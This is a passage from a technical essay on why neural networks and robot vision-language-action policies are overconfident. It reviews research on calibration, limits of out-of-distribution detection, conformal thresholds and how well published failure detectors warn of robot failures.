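Correcting with a single number removes most of the calibration error, so most of that error must have been general overconfidence. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, calibration got worse as networks became deeper or wider, and as designers relaxed the usual penalty on large weights. They say they can't claim these changes caused the problem. They also cite a 2005 finding that neural networks of that time were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no tasks.

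Even the small calibration error in the last row of the table can matter, because that network mislabelled only 1.98% of the house numbers. If its calibration error was all overconfidence, its scores implied an error rate of about 1.54%, and mistakes were nearly 30% more common than that.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule has an odd effect on inputs far outside the training data, which is easiest to follow with a single input.

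Suppose a robot weighs bottles to decide whether they are full or empty, and the bottles in its training data weigh between 0.1 and 0.7 kilograms. Training produces a network with one ReLU unit:

output for "full" − output for "empty" = 10 × max(0, weight − 0.1) − 2

With two labels, softmax simplifies to

confidence in "full" = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

| Weight | Difference between outputs | Confidence in "full" |
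|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | −2 | 12% |
| 0.3 kg | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 kg | 3 | 95% |
| 1 kg | 7 | 99.9% |
| 2 kg | 17 | 99.999996% |

The scores are sensible for bottles. But if someone hands the robot a 2-kilogram hammer, the network labels it a full bottle, with a score that implies a 1 in 24 million chance of error.

Larger ReLU networks do the same thing, for the following reasons:

1. The graph of a ReLU unit consists of two straight pieces. Combining many units gives a graph with more straight pieces, but the number of bends is always finite.
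2. Beyond the last bend, the difference between two outputs follows one straight line for ever.
3. Unless that line is perfectly flat, the difference grows without limit, and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for any number of inputs, a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% along almost every straight path away from the origin. The network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each one. The path eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the gaps between the class scores keep growing. The proof requires a mild condition that rules out gaps that stay constant. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by a fixed number only makes the gaps grow more slowly.

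The theorem doesn't apply directly to cameras, because a pixel has a maximum brightness and an image can't get endlessly far from the training data. It also covers only networks whose outputs are made of straight pieces, which excludes transformers, the design behind most current vision-language-action models (VLAs). Hein and colleagues therefore ran experiments on real images too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, and measured its average confidence on other images. They then trained a second version to have low confidence on random noise:

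| Test images | Normal training | Extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs from the ten categories | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With normal training, the network's confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far too high, given that none of its labels was correct for them. The extra training lowered its confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels. It also greatly reduced overconfidence on house numbers, but made no difference on photographs of other kinds of object, which are the closest of these images to what a robot would meet in a new home.

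A second network could fit the same bottles equally well but slope downwards beyond 0.7 kilograms, and it would label the hammer "empty" just as confidently. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that a single model's confidence can't capture uncertainty about which of the many functions that fit the data is correct. Confidence may still be lower on unfamiliar inputs, as it was for the photographs above, but nothing ensures this.

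### When new objects look familiar inside the network

A network reduces an image to a list of numbers, called features, and then calculates its outputs from them. Training favours features that help to get the right label and does little to preserve any others. Suppose a robot sorts mugs from bowls, and checking for a handle is enough to tell them apart. The network could reduce a kettle with a similar handle to the same features as a mug. The kettle would then get the same confidence score as the mug, because the network calculates the score from the features alone.

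This is called feature collapse. It can happen even if the network has learned a good rule for its task, unlike shortcut learning, in which the rule itself is wrong. Feature collapse also undermines detecting novel inputs by how far their features are from those of the training examples, because the distance is zero if the kettle and the mug have the same features.

Keller and colleagues use a method of this kind on SmolVLA, a small VLA, and acknowledge that feature collapse could make it fail. They did nothing in training to prevent collapse, but when they altered the camera images, the instructions or the robot's reported position, their method detected most of the changes at least as well as the disagreement between two separately trained policies did. SmolVLA's features therefore still held a good deal of information about what was new. Pretraining on varied images and text may be part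 of the reason, since a network that has learned to describe kettles needs features that distinguish them from mugs.

### Imitation without outcomes

The action probabilities of a policy that learns by imitation don't measure success. The reason is easiest to see for a policy that chooses among separate actions, where

chance of success = sum over actions of (probability that the policy takes the action × chance that the action succeeds)

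A policy trained by imitation learns how often the demonstrators took each action, not how often that action succeeds, because its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match the demonstrators' choices. If 70% of them reached to the left of a bottle and 30% to the right, a well-trained policy gives "left" a probability of 70%, even if both routes nearly always work. If all of them picked up a mug by its handle, the policy gives that action a probability close to 100%, even if the robot's fingers slip off the handle one time in five.

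More demonstrations of the same kind would make the policy a better imitator but wouldn't fix this. Developers often keep only the successful demonstrations. A success predictor trained on those would have no failures to learn from, so it could do no better than to predict success every time.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Distribution shift makes all this worse, because engineers normally check and correct confidence scores on data that resemble the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well such corrections hold up. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. That gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They measured the ECE on every version, with and without temperature scaling, and also for an ensemble,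 the average of ten separately trained networks:

| Training data and method | A quarter of versions at or below | Median | A quarter of versions at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, no correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
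| ImageNet, ensemble | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions but much less well for severe ones. T is set using undistorted photographs and stays the same however far accuracy falls. On another task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities on shifted data than no correction.

Categories that were absent from the training data were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture of those and 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, less than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

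Two years later, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image networks from 16 families and found that some of the newest, including vision transformers, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks in Guo's study. Their calibration also declined more slowly as distortions got stronger. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on badly distorted ones. So the finding that larger networks are more overconfident was true of the networks of 2017, but isn't true in general.

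Minderer and colleagues couldn't fully explain the improvement by network size or the amount of training data. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8% when the pretraining data increased from 1.3 million to 300 million images. They suspect that the network's design matters most. In one family of networks, whether the ECE appeared to rise or fall with accuracy depended on the number of bins used to calculate it.

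Both studies are old and tested networks that label still photographs, and their percentages don't carry over to the VLAs that control robots today. But in 2025, Rabanser and Papernot still found the same weakness in image classifiers under distribution shift. Keller and colleagues describe a 2026 simulator comparison of current VLAs by Römer and colleagues, in which disagreement between separately trained policies tracked task success more closely than six other scores did, including some based on how spread out a policy's actions were.

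### When unfamiliar inputs can be detected at all

Better designs and more data have reduced overconfidence, which raises the question of whether they could eliminate it. Mathematicians have studied one part of this question, the problem of out-of-distribution detection. A learner trained only on familiar examples is then given a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and has to tell them apart.

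In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it as the number of training examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

There is a proof that no algorithm can always learn the best rule for detecting unfamiliar inputs if they can overlap with familiar ones and there are no other restrictions. Suppose a robot has trained only on dry bottles, and a wet bottle can look exactly the same to its camera. The best rule is to treat such an image as familiar if wet bottles are rare in use, and to raise an alarm if they are common. The training data contain no wet bottles, so they can't show which rule is right, however many dry bottles they include.

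Ruling out overlap doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the training bottles include one of 0.50 kilograms and one of 0.52. An object of 0.51 kilograms might be another bottle or something completely different, and both possibilities fit the data. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still impossible here under three conditions:

- The algorithm chooses from a set of rules with limited flexibility, in the technical sense of a finite VC dimension. This generally holds for standard networks of a fixed size.
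- For every input, at least one of the rules would flag it as unfamiliar.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept as familiar.

They show that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for simple fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,000,000 possible one-megapixel colour images. In the worst case, the learner would need nearly every familiar image as a training example.

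Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to make detection possible, even if the algorithm can choose any rule. But they also show that detection becomes possible under fairly natural extra assumptions. One is that unfamiliar inputs always differ from familiar ones by more than some fixed distance. The algorithm can then simply accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag everything else.

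If unfamiliar objects always differ in weight from every possible bottle by more than 10 grams, we can divide the range from 0.1 to 0.7 kilograms into 60 slots of 10 grams, and the method makes no mistakes once the training data include a bottle in each slot. With ten measurements instead of one, there would be 60^10 slots, or about 600 million billion. Real objects fill only a tiny fraction of such a space, which may be one reason detectors work reasonably well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the standard tests may have helpful properties like these.

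The theorems show that no detector of unfamiliar inputs works in every possible world. A robot may still be able to detect unfamiliar objects, but its designers have to assume something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. Assuming a minimum distance between the two is reasonable for a dog in a parcel bin, but poor for Koopman's two stop signs, which look nearly the same in a camera image even though the car must respond to them differently.

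### Guarantees for each individual case

Other theorems concern how specific a guarantee can be. Suppose a method predicts a range for a mobile robot's stopping distance, and the true distance is inside the range 95% of the time. If floors are wet 5% of the time, the method could achieve this while being wrong on every wet floor. Conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set such ranges, normally guarantees only this kind of average. An engineer would prefer a 95% guarantee for the floor the robot is on now.

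*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier proofs about methods that guarantee, for every individual input, a 95% chance that the predicted range contains the true value. Without assumptions about the data, such a method must give ranges that are infinitely long on average if inputs vary continuously. This is because exactly the same input almost never occurs twice, so earlier examples can't rule out a jump in the robot's stopping distance at one particular combination of floor, load and speed.

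Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker goal, a 95% guarantee within every group that makes up at least 10% of cases. There is a crude way to achieve it, which is to demand 99.5% on average. Errors then occur in at most 0.5% of all cases, and even if they all fall in one group with a 10% share, that group has an error rate of 5%. In general,

average error rate required = error rate allowed in each group × share of the smallest group

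They proved that, without further assumptions, no method can give ranges that are substantially shorter on average than this one does. To guarantee that the range contains the true value 99% of the time within every group that makes up at least 1% of cases, a method therefore needs about 99.99% coverage overall. Each tenfold cut in the size of the smallest group adds another nine to that figure. At the 99.99% level, standard conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 held-out examples to give any finite range.

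The proof covers every possible group, including ones no engineer would care about. Guarantees become practical if engineers choose a limited number of groups in advance, such as wet and dry floors, and collect enough examples of each. They are also possible for some simple kinds of group, such as all cases similar to the current one, and approximate guarantees are possible if outcomes change smoothly with the input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists several attempts to find useful guarantees between the average and the individual case, but still treats a strict guarantee for each individual case as impossible when inputs are continuous.

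A predictor may also be accurate in every individual case even if no one can guarantee it. But having to name the groups in advance is a serious limitation for rare failures, because someone must think of a condition such as wet floors before it can be included.

### Is deep learning to blame?

There is a good case that overconfidence is a fault of particular designs and training methods. The confident mistake about the hammer happens because a ReLU network's outputs continue in straight lines far from the training data, and other designs don't make it. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a bump to the outputs, and the bumps fade to zero with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that far from the data, such a network returns to equal confidence in every class, which for the hammer would be 50% "full" and 50% "empty". Overconfidence on familiar inputs also looks like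 a fault of this kind, since it varies between families of networks and adjusting a single number can correct most of it.

However, these other designs need a sensible measure of distance, which weight provides but camera images don't. Moving the camera by a centimetre can change most of the pixels without changing anything important, while a hand at the edge of the picture changes only a few. Engineers can measure distance between a deep network's features instead, as Keller and colleagues do, but feature collapse may give images with and without the hand nearly the same features.

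There is an equally good case that the problem affects any learner with finite data. Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem about inputs that don't overlap, and the proofs that Barber and colleagues discuss, apply to every method of learning from examples, and would apply to a person who had only the same examples. Similarly, no learner can work out how often a grasp fails from recordings in which every grasp succeeds.

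The robot's failure rate determines which answer matters more. If a robot fails one time in ten, many of its failures probably happen in familiar situations, where better training and a simple correction can make its confidence scores much more accurate. As engineers remove the common failures, a growing share of the rest will come from situations with little or no training data. A better network can avoid false confidence in those situations, but how reliable its warnings are depends on its designers' assumptions about what it hasn't been trained on.

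## How well current methods warn of a robot's failures

A robot's warning system calculates a score, usually each time the policy chooses its next movements, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Since 2025, researchers have tested many of these scores on vision-language-action models (VLAs). The better ones detect more than half of failures, but they raise false alarms on many successful runs and do much worse on tasks that are new to them. Nearly all the tests used robots that fail often.

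### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is the usual way to choose the threshold, and in its basic form it needs only successful runs:

1. The robot completes n successful runs that played no part in training the detector.
2. Engineers give each run one number, usually the highest warning score it reached.
3. They sort the n numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the false alarm rate they will accept.
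4. In use, the alarm goes off when the score passes that number.

If the next successful run happens under the same conditions as the other n, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 runs. With 99 held-out runs and a = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. The new run exceeds it only if it ranks in the top 5 of 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds for any network and any score, even if the score does not help detect failures.

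The rank can't be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/a − 1:

| Accepted false alarm rate (a) | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 |

With fewer runs, the score the formula requires doesn't exist. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) gives the usual convention for this case, which is to set the threshold to infinity. The alarm then never goes off, so it raises no false alarms but misses every failure.

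*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task to target a 5% false alarm rate, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected, and a particular set can give a higher rate. With 19 runs, the true false alarm rate is at or below 5% only about 62% of the time, and above 10% about 14% of the time.

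The 5% is also an average over situations, so all the false alarms could come from one kind of situation, such as wet floors.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Engineers can limit these in the same way, but they need at least 99 held-out failures for a miss rate of 1%. A robot with a 99.9% success rate takes about 99,000 attempts to fail 99 times.

The assumption that new runs resemble old ones is weakest on new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its threshold on familiar tasks and applies it to new ones, acknowledging that the assumption then holds only approximately. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the small "+ 1" correction, so it treats its error rate as approximate even under familiar conditions.

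Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, checked how often such thresholds meet their targets. They ran 14 experiments in a simulator, each with some tasks held back, and set target false alarm rates between 10% and 50%. A standard conformal threshold met the target in 57 to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on new ones. The result on familiar tasks is consistent with the mathematics, which guarantees only the average rate, so many individual sets can exceed the target. On new tasks, the assumption behind the guarantee did not hold.

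Their own method tests candidate thresholds and keeps only those for which the data show, with 90% confidence, that false alarms stay below one limit and early detections stay above another. In 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the target, no threshold passed and the method gave none. When it did give one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86% of cases. That is a clear improvement, although a false-alarm limit of 15% or more is loose.

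Conformal prediction can also be applied to single movements. In Lyu and colleagues' system, the policy proposes several movements, and a second network predicts how far each one differs from what a human demonstrator would have done. The conformal step adds a fixed margin to every prediction, so that the true difference stays below the total in, say, 95% of cases. Because the margin is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect which movement the robot picks. The guarantee applies to a movement drawn at random and may not hold for the one with the lowest prediction, because picking the lowest favours movements whose difference the network has underestimated.

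### Rescaled confidence scores

The easiest warning score to compute is the policy's own confidence, rescaled with one fitted number (temperature scaling) or two (Platt scaling). Rescaling takes almost no time, but it ranks the runs in the same or nearly the same order as before, so it can't do much for a score that doesn't separate failures from successes. It can also stop working when conditions change.

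Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs in a simulator, with 500 runs for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. These VLAs represent movements as symbols, and the confidence score was the average probability of the symbols chosen for the first movement, calculated before the robot moved. Two of the VLAs describe each movement with seven numbers, such as a rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. Calibration error differed between these numbers by up to a factor of two. Fitting a separate correction for each number, using 100 runs, reduced the overall calibration error by up to almost 20% compared with a single correction. Separate corrections can also change how the runs rank by confidence, because they adjust the seven numbers by different amounts.

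They also gave each VLA 20 rewordings of the instruction and averaged the confidence scores, while the robot still acted on the original wording. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error by up to about 40%, but had smaller and less consistent effects on the other models.

Zollo and Zemel conclude that VLAs' own probabilities can already be informative about success. In two other papers, they were nearly useless as warnings, at least for OpenVLA. Both papers used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. In *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, four scores based on OpenVLA's probabilities had AUROCs of 50 to 54% on new tasks. In *CalVLA*, a similar score had an AUROC of 45%.

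These results don't strictly contradict each other, since well-calibrated scores can still be useless as warnings.

### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data and raise an alarm when they disagree. Römer and colleagues do this for policies that start from random noise and turn it into a movement in about ten steps. At each step, the network outputs a direction in which to change the half-finished movement. They give two networks the same half-finished movement and compare the directions:

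disagreement = average over steps of s / (1 − s) × (distance between the two directions)²

Here s rises from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for the finished movement, so disagreements late in the process count most. Training two large policies from scratch would take too much compute, so the method fine-tunes two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data in different orders.

They tested the method on a simulated pushing task, on simulated household tasks with changes such as new camera angles, and on three real tasks with unfamiliar objects in the background. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing would score 50%. The method scored 64% on the pushing task, 79% on the household tasks and 73% on the real robot, averaging 72%. It raised false alarms in 19% of successful runs, which implies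 that it caught about 63% of failures.

The thresholds came from 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 on the real robot. By the formula above, 10 runs can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 9%.

The main drawback is the cost. Römer and colleagues measured it on the real-robot runs:

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 78% | 251 milliseconds |
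| Two networks | 73% | 89 milliseconds |
| Two networks, simplified calculation | 70% | 32 milliseconds |
| One network with random changes | 68% | 29 milliseconds |

Each decision took about two and a half times as long with four networks as with the policy alone. The simplest version with two networks added only 19% to the decision time but lost three percentage points of accuracy. Networks that come from the same pretrained policy may also share its mistakes.

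Keller and colleagues asked whether the second network is needed. Their method, which measures how far a scene's features are from those of the training examples, scored 500 starting scenes in 0.8 minutes of computing, while the two-network method took 38.8 minutes.

Both methods were good at ranking ten simulated tasks by how often the policy failed at them. The correlation between the scores and the success rates was 0.77 for the single network and 0.75 for the pair. But counting the demonstrations of each task in the policy's training data gave a correlation of 0.82. A high correlation in this kind of test may therefore show only that a method identifies which tasks the policy was trained on.

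Within a task, neither method was good at predicting which starting scenes would lead to failure. The AUROC was 55% for the two-network method and 61% for the best single-network version. One reason is that, after some additional training, about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting scene, which no score calculated at the start could predict. A score calculated during the run can use more information, so these results don't rule out better warnings later in the run.

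### Random changes to one network

Engineers can make copies of the first network and change each copy slightly at random, instead of training a second one. The copies should produce nearly the same movement when the training data firmly determine what to do, and widely different movements when the data don't.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. They work as follows:

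1. They make four altered copies by adding small random numbers to some of the weights in the part of the model that interprets images and text.
2. The original and the copies all plan a movement from the same observation and the same random noise.
3. The warning score is the variance of the five planned movements, averaged over the last five decisions.
4. The robot carries out the original's plan.

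The test covered 6,000 simulated attempts in which objects had moved, the surroundings had changed or the objects looked different. The alarm thresholds came only from successful runs under the original conditions. The average AUROC was 87% and the average balanced accuracy was 76%. When the method caught a failure, its alarm came on average a little over halfway through the run. A simpler method that uses one network and varies only the starting noise had an AUROC of 81% and a balanced accuracy of 71%, though it tended to warn earlier.

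Lee and Har trained the policy on a real arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Of the 50 test runs, 20 failed. The AUROC was 86% and the balanced accuracy was 83%.

The method needs no extra training, but someone has to choose how strong the random changes should be. The best strength was 0.6 in the simulator and 0.1 on the real arm. At 0.3, the AUROC on the real arm fell to 40%, worse than guessing. Lee and Har used 10 failed runs and 20 successful ones to find the right value, although the method is supposed to work without failure data.

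### Detectors trained on the policy's features

A policy's internal features may contain information about success that its outputs don't show. *SAFE* trains a small network to detect failures from these features. The network reads them from the policy's last layer at each decision and learns from recorded runs, each labelled only as a success or a failure. It adds less than a millisecond per decision. Methods that compare ten sampled movements are much slower, and sampling ten took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as sampling one.

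The paper tests three policies on simulated tasks, holding some back to test the detector on new tasks. The simplest version of the detector had an average AUROC of 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, where the best alternative had 74%. The drop may be so small because failed runs from different tasks had similar features. The same version also had the highest AUROC on 13 tasks with a real robot arm.

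An AUROC calculated from the highest score in a run counts an alarm as correct even if it goes off after the cup has hit the floor. The detection rate in the surgical robot paper counts only alarms that come at or after the start of the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake. A "detected" failure may therefore have been preventable or not when the alarm went off, depending on the paper.

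Podolinsky and colleagues also train their detector on different examples of failure. *SAFE* uses every moment of a failed run, so its detector can learn to recognize a bowl that has already been dropped. They use only the moments before the mistake, so their detector has to learn the signs that a drop is coming. They compared the two detectors on new runs of familiar tasks and on tasks held back from training. The figures below are the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged runs at random as they started would score 20%.

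| What was new | Podolinsky, familiar tasks | Podolinsky, new tasks | *SAFE*, familiar tasks | *SAFE*, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, simulated | 68% | 40% | 65% | 40% |
| Combinations of familiar elements, simulated | 67% | 47% | 65% | 41% |
| Whole skills, simulated | 68% | 39% | 63% | 30% |
| One of eight tasks, real robot | 48% | 26% | 45% | 25% |

Both detectors are much less useful on new tasks, and on the real robot they are only slightly better than guessing. Training on the moments before the mistake seems to help most when the whole skill is new. The comparison depends on when each mistake happened, which Google's Gemini, a language model, judged from the videos. If its timing was off by a second or two, a late alarm could be counted as an early one.

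The added computing time is negligible here too, at 0.12 milliseconds per decision for a policy that takes 54 milliseconds. Collecting the data is harder. Podolinsky and colleagues used 3,180 labelled runs, and failures on a real robot can break things. Römer and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer methods that learn from successful runs, as do Lee and Har.

### Confidence trained on outcomes

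Rather than add a detector, engineers can retrain the policy so that its own confidence falls when it is likely to fail. *CalVLA* does this with OpenVLA. The training program pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. It then adjusts the network until its confidence is higher in the successful run by at least 0.2:

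loss = max(0, 0.2 − confidence in the successful run + confidence in the failed run)²

On 100 held-out starting positions in a simulator, this raised the AUROC of the policy's confidence from 45% to 73%. It adds no time when the robot runs, because the policy already calculates these probabilities.

Retraining the policy can also change how it acts. The average success rate fell from 58% to 55%, although with only three retrained copies the drop could be due to chance. The retrained policy's own best measure had an AUROC of 74%, compared with 64% for a very simple detector that used the features of the unchanged policy. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20 percentage points, so the retraining may have gained nothing over the detector. The detector also doesn't affect the policy's success rate, so it is the safer choice on this evidence. The paper sets no alarm threshold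 and tests only tasks that were in the training data.

### A clock that matches the detectors

Many published results may overstate how well current methods warn of failures, because in many tests a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time runs out. Suppose successful runs take up to 20 seconds and failed runs last the full 60. An alarm that goes off after 25 seconds would catch every failure with no false alarms, using only the elapsed time.

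Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested such a clock alongside several published detectors, including FIPER, which combines measures of how unfamiliar the scene is and how scattered the planned movements are. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On a pushing task, it scored 97% to FIPER's 71%.

When Li and colleagues looked only at runs that were still going after a quarter of the maximum time, every run had lasted equally long, so run length could not help predict failure. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% on the pushing task and between 55 and 67% on three other tasks. On those three, it had detected something other than run length, but much less than the full-run figures suggested.

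They confirmed the explanation with 816 new simulated runs of a single policy. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when all runs had the same fixed length and 97% when runs stopped at success. They also examined 25 published sets of runs, and in 21, run length alone could have given a balanced accuracy of at least 76%.

A measure that gives less credit for late alarms provides some protection. On that measure, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks. *CalVLA* avoids the problem by comparing runs at the same moment, and *SAFE* reduces it by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. Lee and Har use the highest score in the whole run, which is more likely to cross the threshold in a longer run. Some of their real-robot failures were timeouts, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

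Li and colleagues separately tested how much a camera-based score adds to a failure detector that already uses the robot's position and movements. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, the score raised the AUROC by about a third of a percentage point, below the two-point minimum they had set beforehand for a gain to matter in practice. But the policy had already used the camera to choose the robot's movements, so this result doesn't mean that vision is useless for predicting failure.

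### No signal works everywhere

The AUROC of a given score varies a great deal between policies and kinds of change. These are the best and worst simulated results for five of them, taken from *SAFE* (new tasks only) and from Lee and Har:

| Warning score | Best AUROC | Worst AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between successive plans | 85% | 48% | *SAFE* |
| Simplest detector trained on features | 85% | 73% | *SAFE* |
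| Unfamiliar features | 97% | 54% | Lee and Har |
| Scatter of movements from different noise | 95% | 48% | Lee and Har |
| Scatter of movements from altered copies | 96% | 64% | Lee and Har |

The mismatch between successive plans had its best and worst results at predicting failures on the same set of simulated tasks, with two different policies. An engineer therefore can't assume that a method that ranks well in a published comparison will work on another robot.

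Studies disagree most sharply about whether novelty is a good sign of failure. Römer and colleagues consider it a poor one. In their tests, two novelty detectors raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful runs, against 19% for disagreement between networks. The better novelty detector caught slightly more failures than disagreement did, about 70% against 63%, but only because it flagged many scenes that the robot could handle. Yet when Lee and Har tested the black cup on a real arm, a novelty detector performed best, with an AUROC of 95% and a balanced accuracy of 91%.

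Lee and Har suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot has only one task in a fixed setting. This is plausible. If it is true, novelty detectors would be a reasonable choice for an arm on an assembly line but a poor one for a robot in a home. But the real-robot result comes from one arm doing one task, with 20 failures.

### From common failures to rare ones

The robots in these tests fail far more often than any robot that a company would put to work near people:

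| Test | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| *SAFE*, real robot | 50% |
| *CalVLA*, before retraining | 42% |
| Lee and Har, real robot | 40% |
| *FailureSpot* (2026), three policies | 19%, 39% and 46% |
| *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026), simulated household tasks | Between 30% and 70% for each task |
| Lee and Har, simulated | Between 2% and 89% for each set of tasks |

This is usually deliberate. *Coherent Moment Propagation*, which estimates a pretrained policy's epistemic uncertainty, used only tasks with success rates of 30 to 70%. It reports an accuracy of 79%, with alarms a little before the halfway point of the longest allowed run. *SAFE* left out one task because the policy succeeded at it 98% of the time. This makes sense for comparing methods, since a detector can't be tested without failures. But it excludes the tasks on which the robot is closest to being ready for use.

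One of the twelve sets of tasks in Lee and Har's simulations comes closest to a test on a reliable robot. The policy succeeded in 97.8% of that set's runs, and their detector's balanced accuracy was 91%. But the set's 500 runs included only 11 failures. Even a detector that caught all 11 could plausibly miss up to 24% of failures in the long run.

By the same reasoning as for success rates, a detector has to catch 299 failures in a row to show that it catches at least 99% of them. The number of attempts this takes depends on how reliable the robot is. For the warehouse arm that makes 600 picks an hour:

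| Robot's failure rate | Attempts needed for 299 failures | Time for one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | About 600 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100 | About 30,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 3 million | 7 months |
| 1 in a million | About 299 million | 57 years |

A proper test at a 99% success rate is therefore quite feasible, and it would be more informative than another comparison on tasks where the robot fails half the time. At one failure in a million, only a large fleet could collect enough failures, and most of those failures would have to be harmless.

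A detector also has to be very good to make much difference to a robot's reliability. If it catches a share c of failures, and the robot responds safely every time, then

remaining failure rate = original failure rate × (1 − c)

Catching 63% of failures cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2.7, which adds less than half a nine of reliability. Catching 90% cuts it tenfold, which adds one nine. Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9999% by warnings alone would require catching 99.99% of failures. If one run in 100 fails, and a detector catches 63% of failures but also raises false alarms in 19% of successful runs, only about 3% of its alarms are correct.

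As engineers remove the missed grasps and dropped objects common in these tests, a detector trained on such failures will also face more failures unlike its training examples. The results on new skills, where the better detector caught 39% of failures in time, down from 68%, are probably a better guide to that situation than the headline figures.

Methods that learn only from successful runs have an advantage in principle, because they don't need examples of each kind of failure. Lee and Har set their threshold under ordinary conditions, and it still worked reasonably well after objects had moved or changed colour. But the researchers had anticipated those changes, which were fairly mild compared with a child running into the workspace.

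Testers can also cause failures on purpose. The surgical robot paper collected 20 simulated failures of each type it had identified, which is enough to reveal a detector that misses a type completely. If the detector catches all 20, its miss rate for that type could still be as high as 14%. The test also doesn't measure the miss rate for failure types nobody has identified.

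## How a safer system can be built around an imperfect network

A system can be far more reliable than any of its parts. A twin-engined airliner can land safely after one engine fails, and a factory can use an arm that misplaces 1% of its parts as long as something else stops the arm before it hits anyone. In the same way, a network with a 99% success rate can do safety-critical work if the rest of the system keeps its errors from causing harm. In a 2025 study, the National Academies say that existing machine learning methods can't on their own get from 97% accuracy to one error in a billion, so engineers have to reach that target with the system as a whole. Their suggestions include fault detectors, extra sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and components that report their own uncertainty.

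If six image classifiers are each wrong 3% of the time and their errors are independent, all six will be wrong about the same image less than once in a billion images. The errors of real classifiers are not independent, so the benefit of combining them is much smaller.

### Backups that fail together

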